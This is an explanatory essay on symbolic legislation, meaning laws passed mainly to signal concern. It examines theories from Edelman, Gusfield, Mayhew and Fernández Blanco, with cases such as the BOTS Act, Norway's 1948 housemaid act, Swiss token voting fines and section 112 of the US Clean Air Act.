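# Symbolic legislation: laws passed to signal concern, and whether narrow AI laws are among them

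## What makes a law symbolic, and how to tell

A symbolic law is one whose main effect, intended or not, is to express concern or a value rather than to change the conduct it addresses. Political scientists, sociologists and lawyers have written about such laws since the 1960s, mostly critically, with examples ranging from antitrust statutes to bans on alcohol. The idea is newly relevant because legislatures are passing laws on single applications of artificial intelligence, such as hiring software, companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and people disagree about how much effect those laws have.

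A recent American statute shows what usually leads people to call a law symbolic. In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFA) with overwhelming support from both parties. It bars data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, from passing sensitive data about Americans to China and other adversary countries. More than a year later, Just Security's *The FTC's Concerning Inaction on a New Data Protection Law* criticised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency responsible for the law, for failing to act on it. In February 2026 the FTC sent 13 data brokers letters warning them of their duties, according to the legal alert *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Data Brokers on PADFA Compliance* (2026), but such letters carry no penalty. Whether this makes the law symbolic depends on how the word is defined.

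### Motive, design and results

People use "symbolic" in three senses and often shift between them. A law can be symbolic in its motive, when legislators pass it mainly so that voters see them act. It can be symbolic in its design, when the text sets no penalty, provides no money or names no enforcer. It can also be symbolic in its results, when the people it binds carry on much as before. The definition given above is based on results.

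Legal theorists have mostly defined symbolic laws by the legislator's motive. Fernández Blanco (2025), in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*, collects their definitions. For the Spanish theorist Manuel Atienza, symbolic laws are those that the legislator does not intend anyone to obey. The German criminal lawyer Winfried Hassemer ties them to deception, meaning a gap between a law's stated and actual purposes. Fernández Blanco objects that these motives are hard to establish, because no legislator will admit to wanting a law to fail and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a statute is badly drafted through incompetence or by design. The data-broker law illustrates the problem. Just Security's *Before Enforcing the New Foreign Data Law (PADFAA)* counts five drafting flaws in it, including the lack of a knowledge requirement and too wide a definition of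 foreign control, and argues that they make responsible enforcement nearly impossible. The same article credits Congress with the right goal. The flaws could be the result of haste or of a wish for an unusable law.

Fernández Blanco proposes a test with two parts. First, the law must be failing in some way, because people do not comply with it, the authorities do not apply it, or it does not achieve its purpose. Second, some part of the community must value a further meaning of the law above its literal one. In some cities, nobody obeys or cares about the rule against jaywalking, so it meets only the first condition and is a dead rule rather than a symbolic one. The American state laws against sex between men, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2003, met both conditions. Men broke them and prosecutors almost never enforced them, but many people still fought to keep them because of what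 they stood for. Symbolism is a matter of degree, and most laws are partly symbolic.

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, shows that a law can be symbolic in one sense but not in another. It forbids brokers to use software or other tricks to get around ticket sellers' purchase limits. The Act was designed to be enforced. The FTC reminds businesses that it can seek civil penalties, and state attorneys general can sue too. Yet the first cases came only in 2021, when the Justice Department and the FTC announced settlements with three brokers. The judgment exceeded $31 million, but the brokers could not afford it and the FTC settled for $3.7 million. Almost a decade after the Act passed, Relix's *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations* still described this as the agency's only use of it.

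Enforcement then picked up. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster, partly under the BOTS Act (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics*). In July 2026 a Georgia broker had to pay $300,000 (Sicurella 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). The Act was never symbolic in design. Its results made it look symbolic for years and then somewhat less so, which means a judgment made in 2020 would have been premature.

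A law passed with sincere motives can also become symbolic later, after it has failed at its purpose. Fernández Blanco gives the example of criminal bans on abortion, which lawmakers surely intended to protect the fetus. She cites estimates that 39% of unintended pregnancies end in abortion in countries with a total ban, against 41% in countries that allow it. The comparison is rough because the two groups of countries differ in much more than their abortion laws, but her point about motive does not depend on it.

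### What voters and legislators get from such laws

The classic explanation of why voters put up with laws that do little for them comes from the political scientist Murray Edelman, in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), an article about the regulation of American business. Edelman was dissatisfied with explanations that put a group's success down to the "apathy" of groups with opposing interests. Unlike apathy, which is a state of mind, quiescence (the absence of protest) can be observed, and it has more than one possible cause. A group may be quiet because it does not care, sees no hope, or has got what it wanted. Edelman distinguished groups that want resources, by which he meant goods or the freedom to act, from groups that want a sign that somebody has dealt with a threat to them.

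In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), Edelman matched these wants to two kinds of group. One is small, organised groups with precise information and a definite material interest, such as the firms in a regulated industry. The other is large numbers of people with little organisation and only a vague, stereotyped picture of the problem. A regulatory statute can satisfy both, because the public gets a law, with hearings and a strongly worded preamble, while the firms keep their position in details that few people follow. Edelman held that the clauses with the least effect on who gets what tend to receive the most publicity. He also argued that because the public feels safe, the organised groups can claim more than they could without the law, so a symbolic law does harm by helping the people it was supposed to restrain. The economist Arnold Kling quotes the key pages of the book in Econlib's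 *A Must Read* (2010).

Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, gives the example of gas and electricity prices. If a private utility raised its rates every year or two without public supervision, customers would protest and demand public ownership or tight regulation. When a state commission approves the same increases, few people complain. Edelman expected this effect when a threat worries many people and the facts are hard for them to check, as when nobody outside the industry knows what a fair price would be. A request for a traffic light doesn't meet the second condition, because residents can see whether they got one. The effect doesn't require a conspiracy, since officials also like to be reassured, and Edelman thought the most powerful symbols came from people who believed in them.

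The evidence that such laws did little is stronger than the evidence that they kept customers quiet. For the first claim, Edelman could point to decades of studies by economists and political scientists, who found that utility commissions and antitrust agencies offered consumers very little protection. He inferred the second largely from the quiet itself. Customers might have stayed silent anyway, and researchers only later tried to test the link directly. The theory also risks explaining too much. In his post, Kling applied it to Elizabeth Warren and the consumer finance agency that Congress had just created, and predicted that banks would get more from the government with Warren in place. One reader asked why financial firms were fighting Warren if she was only a symbol. Another suggested that the fight might be theatre too, but if that reply is allowed, no evidence could count against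 the theory. Organised opposition to a bill is some evidence, though imperfect, that the bill would burden someone.

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield thought the public could get something real from a law with little practical effect. His *Symbolic Crusade* (1963) is about the American temperance movement and Prohibition, the constitutional ban on alcohol that lasted from 1919 to 1933. Gusfield saw the dispute over drink as a contest over status. Abstinence was a mark of the native-born Protestant middle class, who associated drinking with Catholic immigrants in the cities. Writing abstinence into the Constitution settled, for a time, whose way of life the nation officially honoured, and widespread bootlegging did not undo that. Gusfield's temperance voters therefore got the recognition they wanted, whereas the public Edelman describes wrongly believes it has received protection.

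This helps explain why symbolic laws usually survive evidence that they have failed. Schwitters (2016), in *How Law Matters*, describes people who use laws to mark their own position. A voter who supports longer sentences to be counted among the tough will not stop supporting them on learning that they do not work. Someone who wants euthanasia banned as a statement of principle may still want the ban even if it leads to more hidden killings under worse standards of care. Parliaments rarely repeal such laws, and Fernández Blanco observes that removing them tends to fall to constitutional courts.

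Mayhew's *Congress* (1974) gives the best-known account of legislators' own reasons. He assumed that members of Congress must constantly do things that help them win re-election, and he sorted these into three activities. Advertising spreads a member's name and creates a good impression, with hardly any content about issues. Credit-claiming is persuading people that the member was personally responsible for something the government did for them, such as building a dam or tracking down a pensioner's missing cheque. Position-taking is making a public statement or casting a vote to please voters, whatever it achieves.

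The second activity, claiming credit, hardly works for broad national laws. Congress has 535 members, and an audience would not believe a congressman who said "I am responsible for passing a bill to curb inflation." A member can, however, credibly offer a position. One congressman told an interviewer that when he talked at home about an act he had sponsored, nobody took in his part in it, so he stopped mentioning the sponsorship and stressed that he supported the law. As Mayhew puts it, "The position itself is the political commodity." According to the study notes in adambrown.info's *Mayhew*, members earn credit for where they stand and not for whether a law passes or how well it is carried out, so they have little reason to care how it is carried out. The results listed in the notes include symbolism and a preference for blunt, simple acts that everyone can understand.

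Mayhew admitted that the electoral value of a position is hard to measure, though he cited one estimate that an unusually liberal Republican would win at least 6% more of the two-party vote than a very conservative one in the same district. A bigger problem for classifying laws is that almost anything legislators do can be described as position-taking. Scholars have treated both lopsided votes and bills that their sponsors knew would fail as signs of symbolic behaviour. But a law that works may also pass by a wide margin, so the data-broker law's margin shows little except that voting for it was safe.

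### The defence of symbolic law

Defenders of symbolic law point out that all laws carry meaning, including those that work. Fernández Blanco's examples are the ban on genocide and parents' duty to care for their children, which carry great moral weight and which people overwhelmingly obey. Rules about red lights and tax returns also work, though they carry hardly any symbolic weight. Strong symbolism is therefore not a defect in itself, and cannot be what people object to when they call a law "merely" symbolic.

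A group of Dutch scholars went further and recommended a kind of symbolic law. Van Klink (2019), in *Legislation, Communication, and Authority*, distinguishes a negative sense of symbolic law from a positive one. In the negative sense, legislators pass a law for political purposes, such as appearing powerful in a crisis, and the status quo survives. In the positive sense, legislators use a law to change how people think and act by persuasion. They write general clauses that express a value, and officials, experts and the people affected work out together what the clauses require. This approach is most clearly appealing in technical fields, where a parliament often does not know enough to write detailed commands.

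Schwitters doubts that persuasion alone can make a law effective. In his view, a legislature's arguments outweigh anyone else's because a recognised procedure and the power to coerce stand behind them. People also obey for mixed reasons. When a clear rule lets them predict how most others will behave, lukewarm acceptance is enough. Citizens also correct one another, which discourages breaking the rule and may in time change what people want. Van Klink, who once championed the communicative approach, has moved partway towards this view and holds that discussion has to stop at some point so that the authorities can apply and enforce the law. Van Klink has also argued that sorting laws into the good and bad kinds of symbolism involves a political judgment, so it cannot be done on scientific grounds alone.

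These writers mean an expressive effect, a change in behaviour or norms caused by what a law says, apart from the penalties it threatens. This effect can be measured, and researchers have looked for it in cases such as Norway's law on housemaids and Switzerland's token fines for not voting. If a law with tiny penalties does change conduct in this way, it is symbolic in design but not in results, and the usual criticism does not apply to it.

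A symbolic law can be defended even if it is not meant to have any effect. Legislators may pass a law only to state a value they hold, which can be rational and deceives nobody if they are open about it. Fernández Blanco agrees that symbolic laws need not be deceptive, but she does not consider predominantly symbolic laws rational. In her view, a law that people ignore and that misses its goal fails as an instrument of policy, and the legislature should ideally fix or repeal it.

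The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different laws. A resolution honouring a profession or condemning a past injustice can be judged as a statement. But Congress passed the data-broker law as a prohibition, in response to what it regarded as an urgent threat to national security, so it is fair to ask whether the sales stopped.

### Six questions to put to any law

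The arguments so far suggest what to look for. Six questions cover most of it:

1. Whom does the law bind, and with what penalty?
2. Who enforces it, and with what resources?
3. Has anyone used it?
4. Did conduct change?
5. Did the harm fall?
6. What happened to the pressure for further law?

The first two questions are about the law's design, and a reader can answer them from the statute and the enforcer's budget. Answering the third requires the enforcement record, meaning the investigations, charges, fines and judgments under the law. None of the questions is about motive, for the reason Fernández Blanco gives.

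The next two, *efficacy* and *effectiveness*, are harder and easy to confuse. Fernández Blanco uses efficacy for whether people comply with a rule and the authorities apply it, and effectiveness for whether the rule brings about the result lawmakers wanted. Compliance can mean that a person's conduct happens to match a rule, that they know the rule and act in line with it, or that they act as they do *because* of it. Her example is Maria, a restaurant owner in a country that bans smoking indoors. On most days Maria refrains out of consideration for her staff and customers, or because she wants to cut down. Now and then her craving is strong and only the ban stops her. The ban affects her conduct on those days, but a survey that recorded only whether she smoked at work would not show how much.

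Smoking bans are also her example of a law that reached its goal. In Uruguay, heart attacks fell by 17.1% within four years of the ban, and pooled studies from several countries found that hospital admissions for acute coronary disease dropped by 16 to 17% in the first year. Figures like these are direct evidence on the fifth question, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Harm usually falls because people obey the law, but Fernández Blanco notes that a law occasionally meets its goal even when they don't. People can also obey a law that misses its goal because it prohibited the wrong thing.

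The last question, which comes from Edelman, is whether demand for a stronger law fades after a weak one passes. This is called substitution, because the weak law takes the place of a stronger one. Demand may instead persist or grow, with supporters using the first law as a base to build on. The text of a statute doesn't show which will happen.

Journalists and critics tend to go straight to the third question, because the number of prosecutions is easy to find and zero makes a good headline. But there are at least three possible reasons why a law has led to no prosecutions.

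It may mean neglect. The old laws against sex between men are an example: plenty of people broke them and the authorities looked away.

A lack of prosecutions may mean that people are complying. Hassemer counts Germany's criminal provision on genocide as largely symbolic, partly because nobody expected courts to apply it much. Fernández Blanco calls the same provision a success because people do not commit genocide. The number of cases cannot establish either reading. Sometimes the threat of prosecution is enough to make people stop an activity or move it elsewhere, although nobody is charged. But nearly everyone obeys a general prohibition nearly all the time, mostly without thinking of the law, so a high rate of obedience is not much evidence of deterrence either. It helps to know how common the conduct was before the law, or how common it is somewhere without it.

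A lack of cases under a law may also mean that prosecutors used another statute. The FTC's suit against Live Nation and Ticketmaster relied on both the BOTS Act and the agency's general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Had the agency relied only on the general power, a count of BOTS Act cases would have missed the suit. Prosecutors have hardly used FOSTA, the 2018 US law on online sex trafficking, and they too may have brought cases under other laws instead. Checking for this requires counting cases by the conduct they concern rather than the statute they cite.

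A count of enforcement actions can mislead even when it is above zero. In October 2026, ten years after the BOTS Act passed and five after the first settlements, the Justice Department sued a ticket broker called Reps and Company. WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) reports that the company allegedly bought more than 18 million tickets, used thousands of accounts or bots to get past the limits, and made $120 million reselling them. The company has not yet answered in court. If the allegation is right, doing what the Act was passed to stop earned one broker more than thirty times what the first three defendants under the Act had to pay in total.

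## Norway's housemaid law and Switzerland's token voting fines

Researchers have studied how people responded to two European laws with little or no enforcement. Around 1950, many employers of housemaids in Oslo ignored a new law on maids' working conditions. In parts of Switzerland, however, a fine of one franc seems to have kept many people voting.

### The Housemaid Act of 1948

Norway's parliament passed a temporary act on the working conditions of domestic help on 3 December 1948. In 1950, about a year after the act took effect, the sociologist Vilhelm Aubert and his colleagues Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri surveyed 218 housewives and 221 maids in Oslo. They wanted to know whether the act had affected working conditions, and whether people who knew the law were more likely to follow it. *Lovers virkning* ("The effects of laws"), a thesis chapter on how to study such questions, summarises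 their findings.

| What the act required | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| A working day of ten hours at most, as the main rule | About half the maids worked longer, and a tenth worked twelve hours or more |
| A written contract if either side asked for one | A small minority had one |
| A fixed arrangement for overtime pay | Most had none |
| Wages settled every two weeks | Not many employers did this |
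| Regular Sundays off | A fifth of maids had none, and for many more the free time began too late or ended too early |
| Regular time off on a weekday | A quarter had none |

Few people knew much about the act. Of those interviewed, 18% had never heard of it, and a third of the maids and a quarter of the housewives could not name any of its provisions. When asked what had caused recent changes in maids' conditions, only 2% mentioned the act.

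The researchers found practically no connection between knowing the law and keeping it, so a publicity campaign might have achieved little. Six years later, Eckhoff led a similar survey in Bergen, Trondheim and Stavanger to check whether the first results were due to the act being new. The results were much the same, except that people who knew the rules now followed them somewhat more. That exception is hard to interpret, because considerate employers may be more likely both to look up the rules and to treat their maids well.

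The survey is better evidence about obedience than about the law's effect. Nobody had measured conditions before 1948, so we cannot know how many of the households that kept to ten hours would have done so without the law. Conditions may also have been worse before the act, and it may have helped a little. *Lovers virkning* also criticizes the method. The interviewers asked each maid 165 questions and each housewife 136, most of them open-ended, which produced more than 66,000 answers to classify. The researchers said little about how they decided which answers amounted to a breach, so later readers cannot check whether prejudice affected those decisions. This matters less for working hours, where the answer is a clock time, than for whether there was a "fixed arrangement" for overtime.

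The act had no effective rules for enforcing any of this. A maid in a private home was usually the only person who could report a breach, and she would have had to report her own employer. Aubert and his colleagues traced the weakness to a compromise in parliament. Supporters of the law could vote for the text because it appeared to protect maids, and opponents could do so because it would trouble few housewives. The survey set off a debate in Norway about whether legislators had intended this outcome.

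Aubert later used the case in an English article, *Some Social Functions of Legislation* (1966), which argues that laws can serve purposes other than their declared ones. The housemaid act formally declared that maids were entitled to the same kind of protection as other workers. It was largely symbolic in its results and in how its enforcement was designed, but it gave its supporters some of the recognition that Gusfield's temperance voters had wanted.

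Edelman's theory, which is about threats that people cannot easily check, fits the case less well than it first seems to. A maid knew how long she worked, though often not that the law entitled her to shorter hours. The government also returned to the subject after the act passed, appointing a committee in 1954 that reported in 1960, and a revised law followed in 1963. The weak act may have prepared the way for a better one, or it may have delayed better protection for maids by fifteen years.

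People who notice that a law is empty may protest. *Lovers virkning* cites Martin Luther King's complaint, in a 1967 book, that civil rights laws had become worthless to Black Americans in practice. King thought these broken promises were the main reason some of his followers gave up on non-violence.

### A one-franc fine for not voting

For a long time, most of the evidence that a law could change behaviour merely by stating a rule was anecdotal. In one popular example, dog owners in Berkeley, California, apparently began cleaning up after their dogs once the city required it, even though the city hardly enforced the rule. But nobody had compared Berkeley with a city that had no such law, and Berkeley's streets might have been getting cleaner before the law.

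The economist Patricia Funk found a better test in Switzerland, where each of the 26 cantons, or states, sets its own voting rules. In 1951 five cantons required citizens to vote and fined those who did not, usually one franc, less than a dollar. Four of them dropped the duty and the fine at different dates from the 1970s onwards, while Schaffhausen kept both. In *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?* (2007), Funk reported that average turnout fell significantly after repeal, even though the fines had been only symbolic. An earlier version, *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (2004), gives the detailed figures.

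Funk used turnout in elections to the lower house of the national parliament from 1951 to 1999. Because every canton votes for that house at the same time, a dull campaign or bad weather should affect them all in much the same way. The core of the analysis is an equation for turnout in each canton at each election:

*turnout = canton effect + year effect + b₁ × duty + b₂ × postal voting + other factors*

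The canton effect accounts for lasting differences between cantons, such as a local habit of voting, and the year effect accounts for national trends, which matter because turnout was falling almost everywhere. The other factors are population, age, education and unemployment. With these accounted for, b₁ is the number of percentage points that a duty to vote with a token fine adds to turnout.

Funk put this at about 10 points when every canton counted equally and about 6 when larger cantons counted for more. The duty's effect varied widely by canton. It was 16 to 18 points in Aargau, roughly 7 to 11 in St. Gallen and 5 to 8 in Thurgau. In Zürich, the largest of the four, it was about one point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

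One rival explanation is that people had been voting to save the franc. To test this, Funk looked at postal voting, which the cantons introduced gradually and which made voting much easier. If a franc was enough to make people vote, being able to post a ballot should have raised turnout more, yet it had no detectable effect. The test is not conclusive, because neighbours can see who walks to the polling station but not who posts a ballot, so postal voting may have removed one reason to vote while making voting easier. Even so, it is hard to believe that so many people in Aargau had been voting just to save a franc.

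A more serious worry is that turnout may already have been falling sharply in cantons before they repealed the duty, as it had in St. Gallen. When Funk allowed each canton its own trend, the effect in Aargau remained at about 14 points, but in the other three cantons it mostly disappeared or, in Zürich, turned negative. The test is strict because separate trends leave little variation for the duty to explain, but the firm evidence still comes largely from Aargau.

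Aargau was unusual because about 80% of its citizens were voting when it dropped the duty, against 40 to 50% in the others. Funk suggests that repealing a rule has more effect where most people follow it, because more people are affected and because the rule carried more esteem. Zürich may have been different because it had raised its fine from one franc to ten while the duty was still in force. Citizens who felt guilty about not voting when the fine was a token may have felt that paying ten francs made up for it. Similarly, in an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, fining parents who collected their children late led to more lateness, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price. In the Swiss data, a higher fine does go with lower turnout, but nearly all the variation comes from Zürich, and Funk calls the result speculative.

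Funk describes the voting duty as hardly enforced, but officials did collect the tiny fine. They sent a yearly bill or added the fine to the person's taxes, and in earlier times a district officer came to the door. So non-voters got a regular reminder of their duty, and a local official knew who they were. Funk accepts that this may have helped to sustain the norm. Eight other cantons declared a duty to vote without a fine, but she did not estimate the effect of these declarations, partly because citizens might have forgotten about them. The Swiss case therefore supports small, routine penalties rather than laws that nobody applies, and the Norwegian act was much closer to the latter.

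The study also concerns the effects of repealing a law. Repeal may itself signal that voting is now optional, and people might respond less strongly to a new duty than to the end of an old one.

### How a statement of law can change conduct

Rasmusen (2017) remarks in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* that nobody believes penalties explain all obedience. Scholars disagree about what explains the rest. Nadler's *Expressive law and social norms* reviews the main answers, two of which come from the legal scholar Richard McAdams.

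McAdams's first mechanism is coordination. A driver who sees a "yield" sign gives way even with no police in sight, because drivers on the other road will expect it and keep going. The sign works by changing what each driver expects the other to do. This can happen even when two people want different things, as long as both see an open clash as the worst outcome. Two neighbours who claim the same strip of land may each prefer giving it up to fighting over it, and a rule about who owns it settles which one should give way.

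A maid could have used the Norwegian act by pointing to its ten-hour limit, and the housewife might have conceded rather than quarrel or lose the maid. But the maid had to know about the limit and be able to risk a quarrel.

The second mechanism is information. When a legislature requires seat belts, people may infer that lawmakers have seen evidence that driving without one is dangerous. A law can also reveal what other people think. Nadler gives the example of white Southerners in the mid-twentieth century who had begun to doubt racial segregation but kept quiet because they believed nearly everyone else supported it. A law passed by elected politicians can correct such a mistake if people take it as a sign of majority opinion.

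A law may also change the norm itself, the informal rule that people feel they ought to follow. Cass Sunstein and other legal theorists have argued that a law can change what people want to do, even without punishment. People like to conform to their own group, and may come to disapprove of something once the group seems to. Funk distinguishes this from a case where opinions stay the same but people voice them more freely. For example, a citizen who always disliked non-voters may feel entitled to say so once voting is a legal duty. The Swiss figures do not distinguish between these mechanisms, since turnout would fall after repeal under any of them.

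Experiments can isolate the effect of law on norms. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, ran a series with 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. Participants judged acts governed by a legal threshold, as driving is by a speed limit. Acts just inside and just outside a limit are nearly identical, so if people see the second as much less acceptable, the law is the likely reason. The researchers found that laws shift norms, across different samples and ways of measuring norms. This fits an explanation based on reputation, in which people care what breaking a law would lead others to infer about how considerate they are.

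Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, confirmed the effect with about 4,000 people and found little sign that it differed by gender or race. An earlier study of around 800 people, Lane and Nosenzo's *Law and Norms* (2019), found that laws often influenced norms but not always, and perhaps more strongly when a breach was likely to be deliberate and easy to measure. All these experiments measure what people consider acceptable. Someone can disapprove of speeding and still speed, so the results support the claim that laws affect norms but leave open whether those norms change conduct.

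### When it works, and whether companies qualify

The Swiss voters knew about the duty to vote, got a bill that reminded them of it, and could obey it with little effort. It was also clear what counted as a breach, and in Aargau most of their neighbours were already voting. None of this was reliably true of the Oslo households, where people knew little about the act and employers lost an hour's work for every hour a maid had free.

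People also need to be willing to take guidance from the law. Until 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York faced no penalty for ignoring parking tickets, and those from the most corrupt countries left the most unpaid. Nadler suggests that they had brought their disrespect for law with them from home.

Law has even less influence when a rule seems to attack a group's way of life. Tobacco rules met limited resistance of this kind in the United States, where people of all sorts smoked and evidence of harm to others was mounting. The rules probably helped to make smoking less acceptable as well as less convenient. By contrast, the prospect of new gun restrictions has led people to buy more guns. Proposed taxes on sugary drinks met strong opposition from people who disliked being told what to drink, and this reaction to the message helped to defeat the proposals. Carbonara, Parisi and von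 Wangenheim (2010) reach a similar conclusion in *Inexpressive Law*, using a mathematical model in which a law that conflicts with a stubborn norm can fail to have its expressive effect.

Most of this research is about individuals, but Aubert saw early on that business might be different. In *Kriminalisering og moralpåvirkning i den næringsrettslige lovgivning* ("Criminalisation and moral influence in business law"), he reported on a small survey of Oslo businesspeople about price controls and rationing. Those rules criminalised ordinary trade without the support of any settled moral view, and he noted how little anyone knew about whether they deterred people or changed their sense of right and wrong.

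A company that weighs the cost of obeying against the risk of being caught meets some of the conditions better than an Oslo housewife did. It has lawyers, so it usually knows the rule. But its lawyers can also work out what a breach would cost, which may be almost nothing. If ten francs was enough to make Zürich's citizens think of a fine as a price, a firm that routinely puts prices on things seems at least as likely to do so. Guilt also has less influence in an organisation. Managers and engineers have consciences, but each may see only part of a decision, and someone else may be responsible for the budget.

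Coordination could still help in some industries. If each firm would pay for a safety measure as long as it expected its rivals to pay too, a clear legal standard gives each of them a reason to expect that, and it might need little enforcement. But if a firm would save money by skipping the measure whatever its rivals did, the standard alone doesn't remove that incentive.

A law can also influence a company through its customers, employees or lenders. They may learn from a new law that a practice is dangerous or disreputable, and stop buying, resign or charge more. The company then has a financial reason to comply even if no regulator has acted. This works only if outsiders can see what the company does, as a Swiss official could see who had not voted. A law without fines can also have legal consequences that hurt a firm more than a fine would. Nadler, following the legal philosopher Frederick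 Schauer, points out that the state also coerces people by refusing to recognise what they have done, for example by treating a contract that breaks the rules as void.

A company is more like the Oslo housewife than the Aargau voter when outsiders cannot see what happens inside it and a breach has no such consequences. The housewife was also an employer, and she gained from every extra hour her maid worked. The work took place out of sight, and the maid, who had the most reason to complain, depended on her for a job.

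## The US Clean Air Act's rule on toxic pollutants, 1970 to 1990

Norway's housemaid act did little because it had no effective enforcement. Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act of 1970 also did little, even though it set strict deadlines, assigned a federal agency to carry it out and let citizens sue that agency. This was largely because the law demanded more than the agency was willing to impose.

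This section of the Act dealt with hazardous air pollutants, substances such as asbestos and mercury that can kill or cause serious illness. In two decades the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set standards for only seven of them, and those covered only some of the sources, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992).

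### Why the agency avoided listing pollutants

In *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), the policy analyst John Graham described how the section worked. The EPA first had to decide whether a substance was hazardous and, if so, list it. Congress set no deadline for this step and did not specify how much evidence the EPA needed. But once it listed a substance, the EPA had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 to make them final. New plants had to comply at once and existing plants within 90 days, though the EPA could give an existing plant up to two years to install equipment. The agency could reverse its decision only if the substance was "clearly" not hazardous, which is almost impossible to prove. If the EPA missed a deadline, any citizen could ask a federal court to order it to act.

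The limits had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". If a pollutant does no harm below a certain dose, a regulator can find that dose and set the limit well below it. But nobody had established a safe dose for any known carcinogen, and many scientists believed that even a tiny dose raises the risk of cancer. If they were right, the only safe limit was zero, which some plants could meet only by closing.

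The Act's section on toxic pollutants did not mention cost or feasibility. The preceding section, on new plants, expressly allowed the EPA to consider both, so the omission looked deliberate. Senator Edmund Muskie, whose subcommittee wrote most of the Senate's bill, had said that a plant might have to close if it could not control its emissions.

Listing a carcinogen might therefore start a process that ended with an industry shutting down, and officials missed no deadline if they left it unlisted. EPA staff told Congress's auditors they were reluctant to list a substance unless they were reasonably sure that the costs of control would not be grossly out of proportion to the health benefits. They also protected themselves with long scientific reviews. A health assessment took one to two years to write, and outside scientists then took three to six months to review it. In 1977 the EPA identified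 37 priority candidates for listing. By June 1983 it had begun assessments of 19 of them, and the reviewers had approved two.

The delays continued under both parties. During Jimmy Carter's presidency, the EPA listed three pollutants and completed no standards. Under Anne Gorsuch, Ronald Reagan's first EPA administrator, it listed no pollutants and proposed no standards. Graham concluded that the statute itself caused much of the delay.

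In 1970 the Senate committee expected the section to cover only a few substances, and named asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium as possibilities, so a handful of standards was not obviously a failure by that measure. But scientists later identified dozens of suspected carcinogens in the air. Estimates from the early 1980s of the cancers associated with the 37 candidate substances ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year, and the EPA had regulated hardly any of those substances.

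### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, causes cancer in humans. The EPA put off listing it as a hazardous air pollutant from May 1974 to December 1975. David Doniger, a lawyer who campaigned for stricter rules, said the agency delayed because listing the gas would start the legal deadline for proposing emission limits. The EPA proposed limits on the same day it listed the gas.

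Environmental groups wanted the EPA to ban vinyl chloride products that already had substitutes and to phase out the rest. Industry wanted it to compare costs and benefits plant by plant. The EPA accepted that there might be no safe concentration of the gas, but it rejected a limit of zero because some substitutes lacked useful properties, such as being non-flammable, and might bring their own health risks. It also rejected industry's proposal, because section 112 let it consider costs only to a very limited extent. The final rule, issued in October 1976, required plants to use the best available technology. Technology did not count as "best" if its extra cost was grossly disproportionate to the extra reduction in emissions.

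The EPA justified this by arguing that Congress could not have been thinking of pollutants with no safe dose when it wrote the section, because it would have been far clearer if it meant to order an economic disaster. Several legal scholars ridiculed this reading. One EPA official admitted to Congress that some people would say the agency had made a "pretzel" of the section.

The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued for a stricter rule and settled in 1977, when the EPA apparently agreed to tighten the standard and accept zero emissions as a goal. The agency proposed the tighter standard but never adopted it. Another group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, later challenged the decision to leave the rule as it was.

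In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both sides' readings. It held that the EPA must first decide, on health grounds alone, what level of risk is acceptable, and may then consider cost when setting the margin of safety. "Safe" did not have to mean free of risk. The ruling made compulsory zero limits much less likely, but Wichers and colleagues point out that the judges did not define an acceptable risk. The EPA still had to make that choice, which Congress had left to it in 1970.

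### What went wrong, according to Dwyer and Graham

The legal scholar John Dwyer used section 112 as his main example in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), calling programmes of this kind "more symbolic than functional". In his account, as summarised by Mank in *What Comes after Technology* (1994), legislators gain by voting for an "ample margin of safety" and leave the agency and the courts to weigh health against jobs. This is position-taking in Mayhew's sense, because members can vote for complete safety without having to say how many cancers would justify closing a factory.

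In Dwyer's account, an agency resists an absurdly strict mandate. The EPA delayed listing toxic pollutants, and when it had to regulate them, it interpreted the law as allowing it to consider cost. Public debate stays focused on "clean" and "dirty" air while officials make the difficult choices out of public view.

Dwyer also thought that such a law is hard to reform, because a promise of complete safety leaves no room for compromise, and anyone who proposes to weigh costs appears to be trading lives for money. Events in the 1980s fit this description. In 1982 a House committee rejected, by 21 votes to 20, a bill that would have based limits on technology and cost. It then approved, by 22 votes to 20, a bill that kept limits tied to health, but that bill never became law. Environmental groups were prepared to accept limits based on the best available technology if the EPA would list many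 more substances. According to *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, written 16 years after the section became law, they had by then persuaded neither the agency nor Congress.

Graham describes much the same failure but puts more of the blame on the design of the law than on legislators' motives. Earlier Congresses had given expert agencies wide discretion and had often been disappointed. In 1970 Congress tried what Graham calls "agency-forcing", using detailed commands, deadlines and lawsuits to make an agency act. He argues that well-meaning officials respond to a command they consider unreasonable by avoiding whatever step would trigger it. He cites the political scientist John Mendeloff's theory that the more strictly an agency has to regulate each chemical, the fewer it will regulate. The EPA helped fund Graham's research, and he largely clears its staff of blame, but the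 agency's record was similar under successive administrators, which supports his view.

The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on whether Congress meant the section to work. Graham reports the economist Robert Hahn's suggestion, made only partly in jest, that Congress deliberately made the section unworkable so that members could take credit for clean air without imposing costs, and blame bureaucrats when nothing happened. The evidence for this is weak for 1970. Congress does not seem to have discussed carcinogens explicitly, and Muskie was open about the possibility of plants closing.

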